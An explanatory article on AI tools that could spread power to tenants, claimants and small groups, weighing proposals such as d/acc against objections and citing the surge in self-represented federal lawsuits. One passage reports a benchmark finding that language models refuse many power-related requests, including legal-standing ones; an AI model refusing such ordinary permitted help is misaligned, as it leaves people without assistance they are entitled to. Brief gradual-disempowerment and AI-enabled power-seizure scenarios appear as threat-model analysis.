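# AI capabilities that spread power across many actors

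## What it means for an AI capability to spread power

A power-spreading capability is an AI capability that strengthens weaker actors relative to stronger ones. The weaker actors are mostly ordinary people and small organizations, such as tenants, patients, benefit claimants, residents' groups and local charities. The stronger ones are governments, large companies and others who already have lawyers, data and staff. A chatbot that helps a tenant answer an eviction notice spreads power only if the landlord gains less than the tenant from using the same chatbot.

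Discussion of AI and power is usually about how AI could concentrate power. In Harvard Gazette's interview *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier says people talk about using AI for surveillance, control and propaganda, and adds that it "can also be used to resist all those things".

### Power and its concentration

Power here means the ability to get decisions made or blocked, as it does in the study of voting. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) analysed how a legislature's rules divide the formal power to start or prevent action among its members. Coleman also measured the power of the whole body to act. By that measure, the original rules of the United Nations Security Council left it nearly immobilized, and enlarging the council weakened it further. Giving more people the power to block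 can therefore leave everybody less able to get anything done, which matters for any tool that makes objecting easier.

Other definitions are broader. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) follows the sociologist Max Weber and defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even over resistance. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models respond to people who want help gaining or taking power, defines it as the capacity to obtain the outcomes one wants. The narrower definition is easier to check, since an agency either reverses its refusal or doesn't. But it misses the power to keep an issue from coming up for decision, which the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz drew attention to in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. A claimant who never learns that she could appeal loses without anybody turning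 her down, so a tool that only tells people what they can ask for may matter as much as one that helps them argue.

Power is concentrated when a few people or organizations can make important decisions without effective checks by others. The world is some way from the extreme. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company as much as 1%, although almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. It also says that AI might remove one check on leaders, which is their need for large workforces. Running Amazon takes about 1.5 million people, and leaders of large undertakings have to convince their workers that the plan is at least acceptable. A leader with AI workers would not have to, and the more extreme scenarios start from there. *Prioritization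 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, likewise describes the danger as power and resources gathering with those who own powerful AI systems or can use them.

A tool can work against the concentration of power by giving more people a say in decisions or by making existing checks work better. For example, a reporter who can search a ministry's released files in an afternoon is better able to hold the minister to account, even without gaining a say in the ministry's decisions.

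### Choosing what to build first

Developing such tools early would be an example of differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed the idea in *Existential Risks*, and *Differential technology development* (2022) turned it into a principle for governments and funders: delay technologies that increase risk, and advance those that defend against a danger, make a dangerous technology safer or replace it with something less harmful. Low-emission energy is the standard precedent, because governments favoured it without having to stop people from using energy. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes a much older precedent, in which the Mohists of ancient China spread knowledge of defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.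 Applying the principle requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to change when it arrives. The 2022 paper finds that both are sometimes possible, even late in the spread of a harmful technology. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, see merit in counting methods and the design of institutions as technology too. Vitalik Buterin's programme d/acc, for defensive, decentralized and democratic technologies, is the best-known version aimed partly at power itself.

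Candidates for early development fall into four families:

- Legal and bureaucratic help. A man whose disability benefit has stopped gives the agency's letter to a chatbot and gets back a draft appeal.
- Privacy and counter-surveillance tools. A woman with a medical worry puts her question to a model that runs on her own laptop, so no company holds a record of it.
- Fact-checking. A reader sees a dramatic photograph of a flood and asks a chatbot whether it dates from some other year.
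- Aids to deliberation and bargaining. The residents of an apartment block disagree about repairs, and an AI system drafts a joint letter that most of them are willing to sign.

### Why the test is relative gain

The user is better off in each of those examples, but that isn't enough to show that power has spread, because getting a decision made or blocked usually means prevailing over someone else. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats the state, enterprises, people and AI as rival centres of power, describes power among them as relational rather than absolute.

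In an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, *Rewiring Democracy*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders calls AI a "power magnifying technology" that can benefit both the powerful and the relatively powerless, but he thinks the powerful have many advantages in getting the most from it. He contrasts colleagues in Massachusetts, who are experimenting with AI that helps groups reach consensus on policy proposals, with Dubai's ruler, who has promised an AI-built plan for legislation that would cover both local and federal law. Sanders says he can't use ChatGPT to do that, however good the next version is.

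A small calculation with invented numbers makes the point more exact. A weak actor has strength 10 and a strong one 100, so the ratio between them is 0.10 and the gap is 90. One tool adds 30 to each actor's strength, and another doubles it. In a third case, the strong actor runs ten copies of the first tool, while the weak actor can run only one.

The effect of a change in strength depends on how a contest turns strength into results. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two formulas that might describe lawsuits, election campaigns, strikes and wars. If C₁ and C₂ are the two sides' resources, the simplest ratio formula gives the first side a C₁ / (C₁ + C₂) chance of winning. The difference formula gives it a chance of 1 / (1 + exp[k(C₂ − C₁)]), where k sets how much each unit of the gap in resources counts. The last two columns apply these formulas to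 the invented numbers, with k = 0.02, one of the values Hirshleifer plotted.

| | Weak | Strong | Ratio | Gap | Weak side's chance, ratio formula | Weak side's chance, difference formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 90 | 9% | 14% |
| Tool adds 30 to each | 40 | 130 | 0.31 | 90 | 24% | 14% |
| Tool doubles both | 20 | 200 | 0.10 | 180 | 9% | 3% |
| Strong side runs ten copies of the +30 tool | 40 | 400 | 0.10 | 360 | 9% | under 0.1% |

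The flat addition is the hopeful case, like a chatbot that gives everyone the same basic legal knowledge, which helps someone who had none far more than a firm with a legal department. It more than doubles the weak side's chance under the ratio formula but changes nothing under the difference formula, because the gap is still 90. A tool that doubles both sides doesn't help the weak side under either formula.

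Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited contests under near-ideal conditions, with full information and nowhere to hide, while the difference formula suited contests where information is poor and the loser can keep something. A debtor who ignores a lawsuit and loses the entire claim by default is close to the ratio formula, under which a side that invests nothing loses everything. An office that grants some appeals no matter how badly they are written is closer to the difference formula. Nobody knows in advance which formula fits a given dispute, but the ratio is the easier test to pass, because when a tool adds strength to both sides, anything that narrows the gap also raises the ratio, while a tool can raise the ratio without narrowing the gap. So a tool that leaves the ratio unchanged has no good claim to spread power.

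The ten copies are the part of the illustration most specific to AI. A person with a better word processor still types one letter at a time. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of advantage in AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on a user's behalf: whether a person can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many the person can run. The paper compares running many agents to directing a workforce, and predicts that high prices for large groups of them will shut out individuals and small organizations. Its evidence also suggests that the illustration is too pessimistic in one respect. When agents are very alike, their outputs overlap and the returns to adding more can fall sharply, so the tenth copy is probably worth much less than the first, and the ratio need not drop all the way back to 0.10.

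The comparison also depends on timing. While only the weak actor has the tool that adds 30, the two stand at 40 to 100, the weak actor's best ratio in the example. Schneier, in *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, argued that new technology often passes through such a phase. Dissidents, hackers and criminals adopt it quickly because no bureaucracy slows them down, while institutions adopt it later but have more power for it to magnify. Syrian dissidents used Facebook to organize, and the government then used it to identify dissidents to arrest. A trial in a tool's first year may therefore record a gain that the other side later cancels.

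### Four questions for any tool

Nobody can read an actor's strength off a dial, so in practice the test of relative gain comes down to questions that evidence can answer:

1. Does the user get a better result, or only do more?
2. Who else gains from the same tool?
3. What does it cost institutions and third parties?
4. Who controls the tool?

People can produce more with an AI tool without getting better results. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Schneier and Sanders observe that recipients take a lawyer's threatening letter seriously today partly because it is expensive, which shows that the sender was serious enough to pay. Once a chatbot can produce the same letter for free, receiving one is little evidence that the sender is serious. They compare this to birthday greetings, which meant more before Facebook began reminding everybody. A tenant with a chatbot may therefore send more and better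 letters without getting more repairs done. Sharp and colleagues also expect people with equal access to a tool to benefit unequally, because they bring unequal knowledge to it. Useful evidence would compare the decisions reversed, money recovered and cases won by people using the tool with what similar people achieve without it. Counts of users or documents are very weak evidence of such results.

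When an AI capability helps one side of a dispute, the first question is whether it also helps the other side. Schneier and Sanders report that some American defence lawyers already use AI to help select jurors, and that Brazil's solicitor general announced in 2024 that his office would use it to triage thousands of lawsuits involving the federal government, which pays out more than 1% of the country's GDP a year in court-ordered debts. They think AI will make good representation cheaper if it brings junior lawyers up to the level of expensive ones, but will widen the gap if it gives the expensive ones a greater boost. The effect on political campaigning is also ambiguous. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) likens citizens who let AI coordinate their posts to workers in a trade union, able together to answer paid advertising and lobby groups, but notes that wealthy actors can buy the same amplification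 and regimes can use it to manufacture displays of loyalty.

When a tool pleases its users, the burden it puts on others is easy to overlook. Judges and officials can get through only so much work, and a filing that takes a minute to write may take an hour to read, which delays everyone else in the queue. Schneier and Sanders warn that a surge in lawsuits could overwhelm courts unless the courts adopt AI too. They also say the opposite could happen, because better predictions of who would win might persuade more people to settle early. As one remedy, they suggest a court fee that rises with the number of suits a party files, which would burden bulk filers but not a person with a single grievance.

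Who controls the tool matters even if a case gives good answers on everything else. A company that runs the model everyone uses can filter what people learn, keep records of what they ask and exclude those it dislikes. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, borrows George Orwell's view that tanks favour despotism because they are costly and hard to make, while muskets are democratic. Stanley first saw large language models as tanks, but by 2025 he had some hope that they would turn out more like muskets, as models multiplied and shrank enough to do useful work on local machines. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes a less hopeful trend, in which the most capable systems are growing larger and more expensive and closed models face increasing restrictions.

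Equal access to AI doesn't guarantee that power will spread, either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that cheap persuasive AI might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, but power could still flow to the systems' suppliers even when every user has the same access. Openly released models reduce the suppliers' power but don't eliminate it. Sharp and colleagues point out that running a model still takes computers and engineers, and that an agent is of limited use if banks and software platforms won't let it connect. Sanders and Schneier also propose a publicly owned model as a competitive baseline, and Sanders notes that Singapore and Switzerland have already published government-built open models.

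AI companies' choices already affect who gets help. Martorell and colleagues sent 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, requests in which a user wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, to reduce someone else's power, or to take power from someone. On average, the models refused 3.1% of the first kind, 14.5% of the second and 23.6% of the third. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to about 35% across models. Models were also more likely to refuse requests about legal standing than the average request, which could limit how much chatbots help people assert their rights. The test used single messages with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and it measured refusal rather than the quality of the help. Even so, a person with a grievance may get help from one company's model but not from another's, and usually has no say in which requests either company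 trains its model to refuse.

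## The argument for building these tools first, and the objections

The main proposals for building power-spreading tools early come from people who fear an AI catastrophe but distrust the common remedy of giving control of the technology to one government or a few companies. They would rather make the rest of society harder to dominate.

### Three proposals

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, set out d/acc in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) as a response to two camps. The "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, wanted almost all technology to advance faster, while many people worried about AI wanted a single trusted body to develop it. Buterin objected to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best. He gave the example of OpenAI's board, whose five members tried to fire the company's chief executive in 2023 and at first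 wouldn't explain why. He also ran nine small Twitter polls, and in every one a majority preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to a monopoly held by a single organization. The result was the same whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, though Twitter users who answer polls about AI are not a representative sample of the public.

The central idea of d/acc is that free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland could leave its cantons with a lot of power partly because its mountains made it hard to invade, whereas the open Eurasian steppe produced conquerors. Buterin wants technology to make defence easier, as the mountains did. He distinguishes physical, biological, cyber and information defence. Cyber defence deals with attacks where everybody agrees who the attacker is, such as a theft from a digital wallet, while information defence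 deals with cases where people don't agree, such as a dispute over whether a post is misleading.

Most of his examples that bear on power come from the last two kinds. They include Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove they are citizens without revealing who they are. He also likes pol.is, a tool that finds points of agreement between groups that disagree about a lot. He admits that calling this defence is a stretch, and suggests "democracy acceleration" instead. He hardly mentions legal help, the most widely used of the tools discussed here.

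In a second essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains what goes wrong when people drop one part of the programme. If they spread technology without favouring defence, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and taking power permanently. If they pursue defence through a central authority, that authority may itself be the source of danger. And if they try to stop technology, whoever cheats gets ahead.

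The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that society might take fifty years to build all these defences, while human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three, so somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work down. He agreed, and suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that wasn't enough, he wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only while they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, and the signatures would work for all chips or for none, so that armies couldn't easily exempt themselves. The best-known programme for decentralized technology therefore relies, as a last resort, on central control by three institutions.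 Buterin regards both liability and the chip controls as stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine proposed a different sequence in 2025. They fear an "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse, in which governments that depend on oil revenue have little reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Governments and companies that depend on AI's output would have equally little reason to do so. Drago and Laine call the three parts of their plan avert, diffuse and democratize.

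Averting catastrophe comes first because a disaster, or even a near miss, would give governments a reason to impose tight controls on AI, and Drago and Laine expect emergency powers to outlast the emergency. They therefore want to use technology to prevent such disasters. Laboratories would screen orders for synthetic DNA, cities would test wastewater for new diseases, and AI would rewrite old, insecure software. Diffusion means favouring tools that make workers more productive over systems that replace them, and helping people run AI that they control. The democratizing tools are closest to the ones considered here: digital advocates that represent citizens' views to policymakers, help with contracts that were once too expensive to negotiate, and systems that trace which companies lobbied for which changes to a bill.

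80,000 Hours gives tools a smaller role. It describes three routes to extreme concentration of power: a small group seizes an institution with the help of an AI workforce, a company or country becomes too rich for institutions to restrain, or the powerful interfere with everyone else's ability to understand events and organize. Tools for reasoning and coordination are meant to counter the third. They are one remedy on a list that includes sharing access to the best models, protecting whistleblowers and checking AI systems for secret loyalties. The organization doesn't know how much of the problem these remedies would solve together. It also warns that remedies can backfire. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials.

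### The argument they share

These proposals differ in emphasis, but much the same reasoning lies behind all of them:

1. AI reduces how much powerful people need everybody else, so without countermeasures power is likely to become more concentrated.
2. Highly concentrated power is dangerous, and AI could make it very hard to reverse.
3. People can check the powerful if they are able to defend themselves, find out what is going on and organize.
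4. Some AI tools increase those abilities more for weaker actors than for stronger ones.
5. Developers and funders can influence which tools arrive first, and the order matters.
6. Central control of AI, the main alternative, would itself concentrate power.

So developers and funders should bring forward the tools that help weaker actors more.

The proposals offer the least evidence for the claim about weaker actors, which is the claim that the relative-gain test checks. Drago and Laine rely largely on an analogy with personal computers, which they believe turned computing from a tool of large bureaucracies into something that improved everyone's abilities. The analogy supports wide access but doesn't show a relative gain for weaker actors.

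The claim about order is easier to defend. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), points out that it holds even if people will eventually develop every possible technology. A vaccine that arrives a year before a disease is worth much more than one that arrives a year after. It is less clear who would pay for the early work. In *d/acc*, Buterin concedes that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", since a company can't easily charge for something anyone may copy and run. He has designed several schemes for funding such projects. In the latest, jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgments to projects the jurors never saw. Ordinary markets underpay for these tools, which gives funders a reason to step in but also means that useful tools may not get built.

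Better legal help for tenants may be worth having simply because it is fair, whether or not one accepts the entire argument. The argument is needed for the stronger conclusion that developers should prioritize such tools over other things they could build.

### Disorder and misuse

Tools that let people act without anyone's permission will also serve people who want to do harm. Bostrom describes an extreme version of this worry by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is a world where anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have banned physics courses and confiscated windows, but sooner or later people with a grudge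 or an ideology would have destroyed many cities.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

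If Bostrom is right, spreading power is the wrong policy for some capabilities. Persuasion wouldn't help much. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by perhaps 5% or 10%, because for many such weapons a handful of users would be enough. Speeding up protective technology would gain time but fail where destruction stays easier than protection. The remaining options are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, watched by AI, and calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP in total. He doesn't recommend the scheme. He says the possibility of black balls is one more reason for such policing and governance powers, but he doesn't decide whether the reasons for them outweigh the reasons against.

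This objection doesn't seem to apply to legal help or fact-checking. The hypothesis supports policing acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns, and almost nobody feels that way about an appeal against an insurer. Even a large number of bad appeals would not cause harm on the scale of killing 15% of humanity. The objection does apply to privacy tools, because a state can't detect everyone who starts preparing an attack if people have truly private communications. It also applies to the general-purpose models on which most of the tools run, since a model capable enough to argue a complicated legal case may be able to help with much more harmful tasks if its safeguards fail.

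A milder version of this objection does apply to legal help. In one of Bostrom's categories, many people without any malice each do something that benefits them slightly, and the combined effect is ruinous, as it could be with greenhouse gases. He suspects that a gain of less than 1% of annual income could tempt half the population. A free appeal with a fair chance of recovering a few hundred dollars would often pass that threshold, so an office built to handle thousands of appeals might receive hundreds of thousands. People with good cases would then wait longer, though this is a far smaller harm than the collapse of civilization. The remedy is also milder, because a court can fine someone for filing invented precedents without monitoring them beforehand, just as authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards.

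Defenders of spreading power have several replies to the catastrophic version. Drago and Laine want to make the world robust enough that nobody needs a universal surveillance system, although the measures they list include identity checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single controller would reduce some risks of misuse, but adds that competing to become that controller could make rivals more reckless. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He borrowed the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law" and said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend.

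The lack of a trend is only partly reassuring, because Bostrom's argument requires just one black ball, which might appear without a gradual rise in damage first. There may still be a good case for restricting some capabilities, but that case doesn't cover help with appeals.

### Capture by the strong

A more ordinary worry is that governments and large companies will adopt the same tools sooner and buy more of them. 80,000 Hours expects AI to strengthen those with the best systems the most. AI companies already use some models that they haven't released, and access could narrow further if models become more dangerous or competition weakens. Scale also helps, because a landlord with ten thousand flats can test which letters make tenants give up, while each tenant sees only one letter. The legal scholar Marc Galanter called such parties repeat players, and they had the advantage long before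 AI.

Price could widen the gap. Drago and Laine worry about a period when an AI system that can do most of a skilled job costs around $20,000 a year, which is cheap for a company replacing an employee but more than most individuals can afford. They also expect AI to help most at the frontier of a field, where the most talented people already work, which would make outcomes among individuals more unequal too.

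Buterin's own experience counts against assuming that power will stay widely distributed without effort. In *My techno-optimism*, he recounts how Ethereum's community has tried to keep any one piece of software from running more than half of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. He calls a balance among many rival AIs an "inherently unstable equilibrium", since the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead, and nothing would then restore the balance.

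How far capture goes depends on how much a better system adds. In high-speed trading, a slightly better program may take nearly all the profit. In a dispute over a £600 deposit, a brilliant lawyer can't do much more than a competent one, because the terms of the lease are already fixed. Drago and Laine know of no general argument that returns to intelligence are increasing or diminishing, and the answer probably varies by task. Tools should therefore spread power best in disputes where competent help is enough and the weaker side currently has none. The stronger side often has competent help already, so the same software mainly lowers its costs. That can still do harm, since an insurer that can write denials for nothing may write more of them.

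80,000 Hours also describes a favourable outcome, in which commercial competition stays strong, consumers get steadily smarter models, and differences in ability between people matter less. The objection is therefore a prediction about particular markets and disputes, and it could be right about insurance but wrong about tenancy deposits. It is the easiest of the four objections to test, if someone keeps measuring the results after the stronger side has caught up.

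### Irrelevance

Even if the strong don't capture the tools and the tools work, the main sources of power may remain untouched. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, by voting, boycotting and going on strike. Second, institutions need people's labour and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been present in every society so far.

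The argument is that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less. If AI does most of the work, revenue from AI companies' profits can replace income tax. If machines do the policing and fighting, no soldiers or police officers are left to refuse an order. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and states under military pressure have a similar reason to give up oversight.

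From this angle, a better appeal letter looks minor because it helps a citizen use a right but gives the government no reason to keep granting it. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force against a regime with an automated economy and army. Even if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, Kulveit and colleagues note, citizens will have lost their economic leverage over the state while the state gains leverage over them.

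Their own remedies include some of these tools, such as AI delegates that argue for people's interests and keep up with faster competitors, and tools for collective bargaining. But they think making influence easier isn't enough. Even a direct democracy might serve its citizens badly over time, because the government would follow public opinion however an AI-saturated culture changed it.

The best reply is that people still have labour to withhold and votes that politicians need, so tools that help them organize could be most useful in the next few years, while people can still win rules that outlast their own economic importance. Drago and Laine's suggestions include a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards, and a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies. They admit that tools for human workers won't protect people's position forever, but argue that temporary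 solutions can still be worth pursuing.

It is uncertain how long the opportunity will last, and recent evidence suggests it will be shorter than Drago and Laine hoped. They relied partly on measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. On the trend they saw, AI would need almost seven years to handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability. METR has since measured faster progress, though mainly on software tasks, and Drago and Laine expected vague work that depends on context to be automated last. Even so, anyone who relies on this reply should probably plan for less time than they did.

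Another reply is that the forecast may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But customers without incomes buy less, and angry voters elect governments that restrict data centres. Either could slow the investment that progress depends on. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI-run companies might eventually trade mostly with one another, so growth would continue without human customers. This seems possible, but the economy would first have to get through a period when it still needed human customers while making them poorer.

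### Weak institutions

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. If the state is too weak, people live with feuds, or under customs so strict that the book calls them a cage of norms. The state becomes despotic if society is too weak. The corridor is the space between these two conditions, where state and society each have to keep growing to match the other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in the same place.

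Strengthening citizens against the state therefore isn't always good for them. If a court can barely hear the cases it has, a tool that lets everybody contest everything could leave it unable to protect anyone. Coleman's analysis of the Security Council suggests a similar problem, since wider power to block decisions left the whole body less able to act.

The disagreement with d/acc shows in Buterin's examples. He admires Switzerland, which has a working state, but also Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where people long kept out of the reach of governments. By the standard of *The Narrow Corridor*, being out of the government's reach is not the same as being free, because the weak still need protection from their neighbours. Similarly, a tenant with an excellent chatbot still needs a judge to hear her and an official to enforce the order. Buterin sees some of the difficulty, granting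 in *My techno-optimism* that a distant emperor leaves room for local strongmen to steal and oppress. He also describes how hard decentralized groups find it to deal with harm. When he proposed letting participants in an Ethereum funding scheme pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, many of them hated the idea. He notes that mob justice is the standard example of decentralized government going wrong.

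But the Red Queen effect may also be a reason to build these tools, because pressure from better-equipped citizens can make a state more capable. A benefits office that repeatedly loses the same kind of appeal learns which rules its staff misapply. A court with twice as many filings might simplify its forms, hire clerks or use AI to sort cases. Drago and Laine want governments to make such improvements deliberately, with more competent bureaucracies and faster courts and legislatures, so that an executive using AI can't act too quickly for others to check it.

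Institutions can also respond by raising fees, shortening deadlines or closing the channel. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that the contest between state and society can become an attempt by each side to destroy the other, as they think happened in Weimar Germany. Institutions with spare money and public trust seem more likely to respond well, so the same tool could help in one country and do harm in another.

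### What would count as evidence

Actual uses of the tools can test some of these objections better than others. They provide the least evidence about the irrelevance objection, because every case so far comes from a society that still depends on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. For example, a union winning a pay rise with the help of AI is little evidence that people could influence an employer with no staff.

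| Objection | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder and misuse | Submissions multiply while the number that succeed barely moves, and everyone waits longer. People use privacy or identification tools to harass others or to hide serious crimes. | Successful claims rise along with submissions. Modest fees or penalties stop most abuse. |
| Capture | Insurers, landlords or lobbyists adopt the same tools, and the weaker side's early gains disappear. | The weaker side still wins more often, or recovers more money, after its opponents have AI too. |
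| Irrelevance | Users win single cases, and the institution then changes the rules to shut out the next ones. Gains never extend to pay, ownership of AI or control of the police. | Groups use the tools to win lasting laws or contracts, especially ones that govern AI itself. |
| Weak institutions | Courts and agencies make worse decisions, or close the channels that people were using. | Courts and agencies add capacity, correct repeated mistakes and decide sooner. |

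## Lawsuits filed without lawyers in US federal courts

US federal courts are a good place to start testing these objections because they have recorded for decades whether each party had a lawyer. They hear cases about federal law, such as civil rights claims, and larger disputes between people from different states. The federal system is hard to use for pro se litigants, the people who go to court without a lawyer. A case starts with a complaint, which must show why the court may hear the dispute and give enough facts to make the claim plausible. If it doesn't, the judge can dismiss the case before anyone examines the evidence. Chatbots can now draft a complaint in minutes for almost nothing.

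### What a drafting tool can and can't replace

Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), explained the difficulty by looking first at the parties and then at the rules. He distinguished one-shotters, who rarely go to court, from repeat players, who fight many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them. The victim of a car crash is a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player. Galanter listed nine advantages of repeat players, which the table condenses into seven. The last column is a rough judgment of how much a drafting tool would help a one-shotter catch up.

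| Repeat player's advantage | Example | Help from a drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead | The landlord writes the lease and asks for the deposit. | Little, unless the tenant uses the tool before signing |
| Expertise and a low cost per case | An insurer's lawyers reuse last month's brief. | A lot, at least in simple cases |
| Familiarity with court staff | A clerk schedules a creditor's cases for the same day. | None |
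| A reputation in bargaining | Opponents know that the company carries out its threats. | Some, because a threat to sue is more believable when suing is cheap |
| Playing the odds | An insurer can afford to lose one case in a long series. | None |
| Influence over the rules | A company lobbies, and settles cases that might set a bad precedent. | Little for one person |
| Getting good rules applied | A company pays staff to make sure that a favourable rule takes effect. | Some, because the tool can tell people which rules protect them |

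A drafting tool reduces an opponent's advantage in expertise more than its other advantages, which is a big change for someone who otherwise couldn't have filed at all. But a tenant facing eviction still risks losing her home, so she has more at stake in the case than a landlord who owns many flats.

Galanter's *Afterword*, published the following year, used civil court records from Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee to show that the gap was large. Businesses and government bodies won completely in 65% of the cases they brought against individuals, while individuals won completely in only 20% of the cases they brought against organizations. Organizations also sued far more often. Out of every 100 lawsuits, 26 ended in complete victory for an organization over an individual, and about 3 in complete victory for an individual over an organization. Galanter acknowledged that these figures didn't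 directly prove that the nine advantages were responsible. A lender suing over an unpaid loan, for example, may simply have an easy case.

### A surge of plaintiffs

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, the share filed pro se (without a lawyer) stayed close to 11%. It was 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, which began two months before ChatGPT's release, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts another 29,323 in 2026 up to May. If that count starts in October, when the courts' fiscal year begins, filings were running at 44,000 a year or more.

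Almost all of the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, who filed about 19,700 cases a year between 2015 and 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Shah and Levy grouped cases by how common self-representation was before AI. The share of self-represented cases rose sharply where many people already went without lawyers, as in civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination cases. It barely changed in patent, product liability and insurance cases. We would expect this if chatbots mainly help people write a clear account of what happened to them, since a patent case also requires months of gathering evidence and questioning experts. The pattern fits the earlier suggestion that these tools should spread power best where competent help is enough.

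All but six states had more pro se filings in 2025 than in their busiest year before AI, so a local cause, such as a policy change at one court, is unlikely.

Vermont had by far the largest rise, with pro se filings going from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Immigration applicants, some of whom had waited two years or more for a decision, began sharing instructions online for suing the head of the immigration agency to make it decide. One popular Reddit guide's author had drafted the petition with Microsoft's free Copilot, then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to improve it. Applicants chose Vermont because its small court worked quickly. Sharing instructions helped these one-shotters pick a favourable court and reuse a document that had worked before, which are advantages that repeat players normally have and that a drafting tool doesn't supply.

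Individual pro se cases also generated more activity. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the lines in a court's record that note each motion, response, order or hearing. By the second quarter of 2025, the average court was getting 158% more entries from pro se cases in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case had risen by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases rose by roughly 87%. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case, probably because lawyers use AI too. Cases without lawyers now generate about as many entries as cases with them, but this doesn't show that they are going equally well, because an entry can record an order to correct a mistake as well as a winning motion.

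### How much of the surge is due to AI

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and say they can't identify the effect of AI on filings. Everyone with an internet connection got access to the same chatbots at the same time, so there is no group of courts or litigants without AI to compare with. They can only compare the years before and after ChatGPT's release, and anything else that changed after 2022 could account for part of the difference.

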